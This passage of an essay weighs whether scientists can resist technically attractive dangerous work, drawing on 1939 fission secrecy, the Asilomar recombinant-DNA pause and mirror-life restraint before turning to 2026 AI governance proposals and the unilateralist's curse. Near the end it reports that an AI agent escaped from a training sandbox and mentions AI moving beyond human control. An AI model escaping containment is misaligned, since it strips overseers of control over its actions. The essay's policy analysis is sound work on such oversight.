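An engineer who only wants to make a model work, and doesn't care what anyone learns from it, is better described as lacking curiosity than as having too much. The members of the Monday team, by contrast, badly want to know what the larger model will do, and making them more curious about the consequences would only make them start sooner. Wondering about consequences is a good remedy when a person can find the answer by reading, testing a smaller system or asking a colleague, but a bad one when the only way to find out is to do the dangerous thing.

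The people who raised the alarm in 2026 did not lack curiosity either. Evan Hubinger and Jakub Pachocki have plainly thought hard about what AI might do, and they keep working on it. Even Bengio is a doubtful example of incuriosity. He blames the wish to think well of oneself, and someone who avoids a question for that reason may already suspect the answer.

### What remains of the charge

A defensible charge would be narrower than "curiosity is driving us to catastrophe". A researcher is at fault if her interest in making a system work leads her to neglect questions about its dangers that she could have answered safely. This is true whether curiosity or money started the race, and whether or not her estimate of the risk is right. It also applies to a safety researcher who enjoys a theory of disaster so much that she doesn't look for a more mundane explanation.

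Outsiders can partly check this charge without knowing what the researchers were thinking. They can list the questions about a project's dangers that somebody could have answered at the time, and see which ones the researchers asked. Unasked questions would show that something had gone wrong. To blame fascination in particular, outsiders would also need to compare these researchers with equally busy ones on duller projects.

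## Can the pull be resisted?

Scientists have held back from attractive work several times, in one case for years. Their restraint lasted longest where a journal, funder or government could enforce it, and failed quickly when it depended on everyone agreeing.

### Keeping quiet about fission

In January 1939 physicists around the world learned that a uranium atom could split. If each split released enough neutrons to split more atoms, a chain reaction was possible, and perhaps a bomb. Leo Szilard feared that Germany would build one first, and asked physicists in America, Britain and France to stop publishing on the subject. Enrico Fermi disliked the idea but went along with his colleagues. When physicists at Columbia University found these neutrons that March, they sent their papers to the *Physical Review* to record the date, and asked the editor not to print them yet.

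Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris had also found the neutrons and had already published. Szilard's allies cabled to ask the team to withhold its next results. The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press already knew of similar work. The Americans gave up and let their own papers appear in mid-April. A week later the French published an estimate of how many neutrons each split nucleus released, and within days German physicists wrote to their government about nuclear explosives.

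A second attempt to hold back papers went better. In 1940, with Europe at war, the physicist Gregory Breit organised a committee to review papers on uranium. American journal editors sent it the papers, and it asked the authors to withhold sensitive ones. The committee was still getting started in June, when the *Physical Review* printed a paper on the first element heavier than uranium and British scientists protested. After that the system worked, and plutonium papers written in 1940 and 1941 did not appear until 1946.

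Physicists who delayed publishing their fission research lost little, since the journals kept the original dates and two of the plutonium researchers later shared a Nobel Prize. But in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing articles on fission, and he wrote to Stalin that the Americans must be working on a bomb.

However, these physicists continued their research after they stopped publishing it. Szilard spent the same years trying to make a chain reaction work. The episode shows that scientists can resist the desire for credit, but it isn't evidence that they can resist a technically sweet problem.

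### The pause on recombinant DNA

Biologists in the 1970s did put off experiments. In 1971 Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to move genes from an animal virus into a common bacterium. Another biologist, Robert Pollack, telephoned him to object. Berg was annoyed, but he consulted others and shelved the experiment. By 1973 researchers had found fairly easy ways to join DNA from different species, a technique known as recombinant DNA. In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain kinds of experiment until somebody had assessed the danger. The signers included Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had invented the most useful method and had a good deal to gain from using it.

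As far as anybody knows, everyone complied with the pause. In February 1975 about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and agreed to replace it with rules. The more dangerous an experiment seemed, the more secure the laboratory had to be, and for many experiments researchers had to use weakened bacteria that were unlikely to survive outside the lab. A few experiments remained off limits. The US National Institutes of Health, which paid for much of the research, made the rules a condition of its grants in 1976.

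The pause delayed the field by about seven months, and the rules then added time and expense. The Institutes began relaxing them in the late 1970s, when no harm had appeared. James Watson, co-discoverer of DNA's structure, had signed the 1974 letter but came to think it was a mistake. Other critics complained that the organisers had kept ethics and biological weapons off the agenda, and that most of the people who decided when to resume the experiments wanted to do them.

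Even with the rules in place, competition tempted researchers. In 1977 a team at the University of California, San Francisco, racing a Harvard group to copy the rat insulin gene, used a DNA carrier that the Institutes had not finished approving. The team destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier.

Asilomar is a good example of what Manson calls epistemic caution, because the scientists waited for a safer way to get the same knowledge. But Berg and his colleagues always expected to resume the work, and that must have made it much easier to stop.

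### Mirror life

The researchers who turned against mirror life did not expect to start again. Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images, like a pair of gloves, but life uses only one form of each. A mirror organism, which nobody has made, would consist entirely of the opposite forms. Making one would obviously appeal to anyone who wants to understand life by building it. Ireland (2026), in *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'*, explains that individual mirror molecules are already attractive as drugs because they seem to last longer in the body.

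The first warning about mirror life came long before anyone could try to make it. In *Opening remarks* to a workshop, Smith (2025) quoted a 1992 letter to *Science* that advised people who synthesise life to "consider these matters in detail before getting started". This reversed Oppenheimer's order, in which scientists build first and debate what to do afterwards, but the advice was not binding. The EU, the US and China all later funded mirror-life projects, some as recently as 2019.

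In December 2024, 38 researchers from nine countries published a much fuller warning in *Science*. Scientists had already begun early work towards mirror bacteria, though according to JCVI, an American genetics institute, the ability to make them was at least a decade away. The Biologist reported that some of the 38 had worked on creating mirror life before deciding against it. One was Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who had been trying to build a mirror cell and changed course after studying the risks. At Asilomar, built-in safety features had allowed scientists to resume their research. In a passage quoted by Common Dreams, the 38 researchers argued that nobody should create mirror organisms, even with such features, unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous.

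Adamala and the others gave up a line of research, and with it the chance of being first. This is perhaps the nearest modern equivalent of Aquinas's *studiositas*, since they kept their desire to know but redirected it. But they decided early, and a project that needs ten more years of work is less sweet than the hydrogen bomb design of 1951, which its inventors expected to succeed. The researchers could also keep working on mirror molecules, which offer most of the medical benefits.

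So far the restraint has held. Several American funders have confirmed that they will not pay for research aimed at creating mirror life, and in July 2026 Ireland knew of no group that was trying. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Glickstein, 2026) estimates that its creation could be 10 to 30 years away. Scientists have also kept discussing it. Slides from the US National Academies list the Spirit of Asilomar conference in February 2025 and later meetings in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. The Academies also published the proceedings of their own workshop as *Mirror Image Biology* (2026).

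The harder question now is what else to restrict. Biologists have good reasons to make mirror molecules and to try to build ordinary cells from scratch, but progress in both fields could make a mirror cell easier to build. In March 2026 the UN's scientific advisory board warned that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, and that falling costs could let more people attempt it. *How Seriously Should We Take The Threat of Mirror Life?* (Cara, 2026) describes scientists pushing for a ban or heavy restrictions. In the University of Kent's *A New Social Compact to Grapple with ‘Mirror Life’*, the organisers of another workshop instead suggest approaching mirror life as a "learning technology".

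Some of the scientists who wrote the 2024 warning argue in Think Global Health that scientific self-restraint is not enough and that governments must turn it into lasting policy. NTI's *Risky Business* proposes that funders require a risk assessment with every grant application and that international bodies write the rule against creating mirror life into their agreements.

### Why it worked, and whether AI is similar

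All three fields were small enough for one scientist to contact the key people directly, as Szilard did by letter and Pollack by telephone. In each field, someone described the danger early. There was little money in the work. The first US government grant for chain-reaction research was $6,000, and Genentech, the first well-known company to use recombinant DNA, opened only in 1976. The scientists also made their decision before anyone had done what they feared.

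These conditions are not sufficient. The attempt of spring 1939 met all of them but collapsed within weeks because nobody could stop Joliot-Curie from publishing. By 1940 editors could at least delay a paper, and the war gave authors a reason to agree. The biologists of 1975 depended on grants from an institution that could withdraw them, and anyone who wants to build a mirror cell will also need funding.

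AI clearly meets only one of the conditions. People described the danger early, and Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* came out in 2014, when AI programs could do very little. The field is no longer small, since more than a thousand employees of AI companies signed the July statement alone. But only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, so a government would have few companies to deal with.

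The money involved is far greater. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and estimating its potential market at $30 trillion while its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown. Karpf believes Amodei's worry is sincere, but notes that he was "not worried enough to delay going public". Galloway (2026), in *Oppenheimer, Inc*, is harsher about founders who recognize the danger only after becoming billionaires.

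Capable AI already exists and people rely on it, so it is too late for AI researchers to decide whether to invent it. They could still decide whether to build a superintelligence, because none exists yet. But they would find it harder than the mirror-life researchers did to keep the useful part of the work and drop the dangerous part, because they expect the same general abilities to cure diseases and to cause harm.

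### Reversing Oppenheimer's order

Oppenheimer said that scientists go ahead with the work first and argue afterwards about what to do. They could instead decide at the planning stage, before anyone has a success to defend, which results would stop the work and who will judge them. This deals directly with postponement. It also helps against distortion, because Nadia, the researcher whose estimate fell from 10% to 4%, would have to explain the change to someone who had the old figure. It helps less against overriding, since people who admit the danger and still want to go on can abandon the agreement.

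People can also abandon an early decision when the work succeeds. The General Advisory Committee argued about the hydrogen bomb in 1949, well before anybody knew how to build it, but Oppenheimer still changed his mind in 1951.

AI companies have tried a version of this. Anthropic published the first "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023, OpenAI followed with its Preparedness Framework that December, and Google DeepMind published a similar document in 2024. Under each policy, the company names dangerous abilities, such as giving a beginner real help in making a biological weapon, and tests its models for them as they improve. It also sets out in advance the protections it must have in place before releasing a model with such an ability, or in some cases before training it further.

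Writing down a threshold before a model exists is a real improvement on building first, because an engineer excited about the model then faces a question set in advance. The weakness is that the same company writes the threshold, runs the tests, decides whether the model has crossed it and can rewrite the document. Borderline test results leave plenty of room for distorted judgment.

Companies have rewritten these documents. In 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to hold back training unilaterally whenever its safeguards were not ready, arguing that pausing alone would do little good while others carried on. That may well be true, but a company that thinks so will keep to its threshold only as long as its competitors do the same.

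### The unilateralist's curse

Even when every group in a field is careful and honest, letting each decide for itself can go badly, as Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg showed in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (2016). When any one of several groups can take a step that affects everybody, the step happens if just one decides in favour. Each group's estimate of whether the step is a good idea contains some error, and the group that acts will tend to be the one whose error was the most optimistic. So the more groups there are, the more likely it is that someone takes a step that most of them rightly think is a mistake.

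Suppose 20 groups could each run a dangerous experiment that ought not to happen. Each judges well and has only a 5% chance of wrongly going ahead. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 hold back is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance that at least one goes ahead is about 64%.

Now suppose the experiment is technically sweet and everyone in the field feels the pull, which raises each group's chance of wrongly going ahead from 5% to 10%. Any one group still looks responsible, since it would decide correctly nine times in ten. But the chance that at least one of the 20 groups goes ahead rises to 1 − 0.90^20, about 88%.

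Better character helps less than one would hope. If each of 20 groups halved its error rate from 5% to 2.5%, the chance of at least one mistake would still be about 40%. To bring it below 10%, each group would have to be wrong no more than about once in 190 decisions. Having fewer groups would help more. With five groups, the chance of at least one mistake is about 23% at a 5% error rate and about 41% at a 10% rate. The UN board's warning about mirror life matters because if the work gets cheaper, more groups will do it, and the risk will rise even if nobody becomes less careful.

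The calculations assume that the groups err independently, but a shared fascination might make them err together. In the extreme case, they would all go ahead or all hold back, and the chance of a mistake would be 10%, the same as for one group. That is lower than the risk with independent groups, but if they made the mistake, no group would be left to object.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that groups not make the decision alone. The groups could talk and share their evidence, let a body such as a regulator decide, or agree to act only if a majority would. A researcher who thinks a step is safe when 19 informed colleagues think it dangerous should suspect that she is being too optimistic. However, the majority may be wrong, and a rule that lets any one member veto a step blocks too much.

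The curse is also why conscientious people often change little by leaving. Joseph Rotblat left the bomb project and Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, but the work continued.

### The limits proposed in 2026

The heads of the leading AI companies now say they want limits on everyone, which is the kind of remedy the curse requires, provided somebody enforces them. In September 2026 Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would admit embedded evaluators, as Anthropic has promised to do. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with government help where the law is an obstacle. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. He did not want to halt training, but he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the risk.

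Karpf objects to letting the industry design its own regulation, and thinks that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic. Amodei compares embedded evaluators with the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf answers that banks accept supervisors because governments require them to. He also asks who would pay the evaluators, since someone earning a fifth of what the company's staff earn will eventually apply for a job there.

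*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing of the frontier in general. The speed limit would require a company to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a significantly more capable new model to improve the abilities of later ones.

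Anthropic will begin by itself with 14 days, which could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI improving* (2026). Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic has also delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve its security and alignment. Parekh reports that Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day. One morning's price is weak evidence, but investors evidently did not see the delay as a heavy sacrifice.

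The mathematician Olle Häggström, a longtime writer on AI risk, thought a 14-day wait was hardly worth offering. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of models would bring AI beyond human control. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days, assuming no progress during the waits. By the same arithmetic, the waits Amodei wants in law would add 360 to 540 days. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely, but he does not name a result that would persuade him.

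Hours after Amodei's essay, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman. Altman and Brockman want companies to agree on limits to how far a superintelligence may exceed people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people become more capable. A company would have to show that it had enough safeguards before passing each threshold.

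They suggest measuring progress by perplexity, a score for how well a model predicts text. Roughly, a model with a perplexity of 4 is as unsure of the next word as someone choosing among four equally likely ones, so a lower score is better. Developers can calculate it without waiting to see what the model does in the world, so it works well for a limit set in advance. But because it measures only prediction, a model can gain dangerous skills in later training without its perplexity changing.

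Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to one that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, calls their proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. In 2023 OpenAI was already calling for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, but admitted that it did not know how to design it.

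OpenAI has at least stopped once. It says it paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, "at a real competitive cost", after an agent escaped from a training sandbox. But the company was deciding only about its own work, it acted after something had gone wrong, and it released a new model the same month.

Some critics want a company to stop for good without waiting for the others, a position called SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally and Raise Awareness". Häggström supports it, arguing that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever competitors do. In the example with 20 groups, one group's withdrawal lowers the chance of a mistake only from about 64% to about 62%, so the case for stopping alone rests mostly on raising awareness. If the leader in a field stopped and explained why, others might follow. Adamala and her colleagues did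 roughly that with mirror life, and funders followed, but they had no shareholders and were a decade away from having anything to sell.
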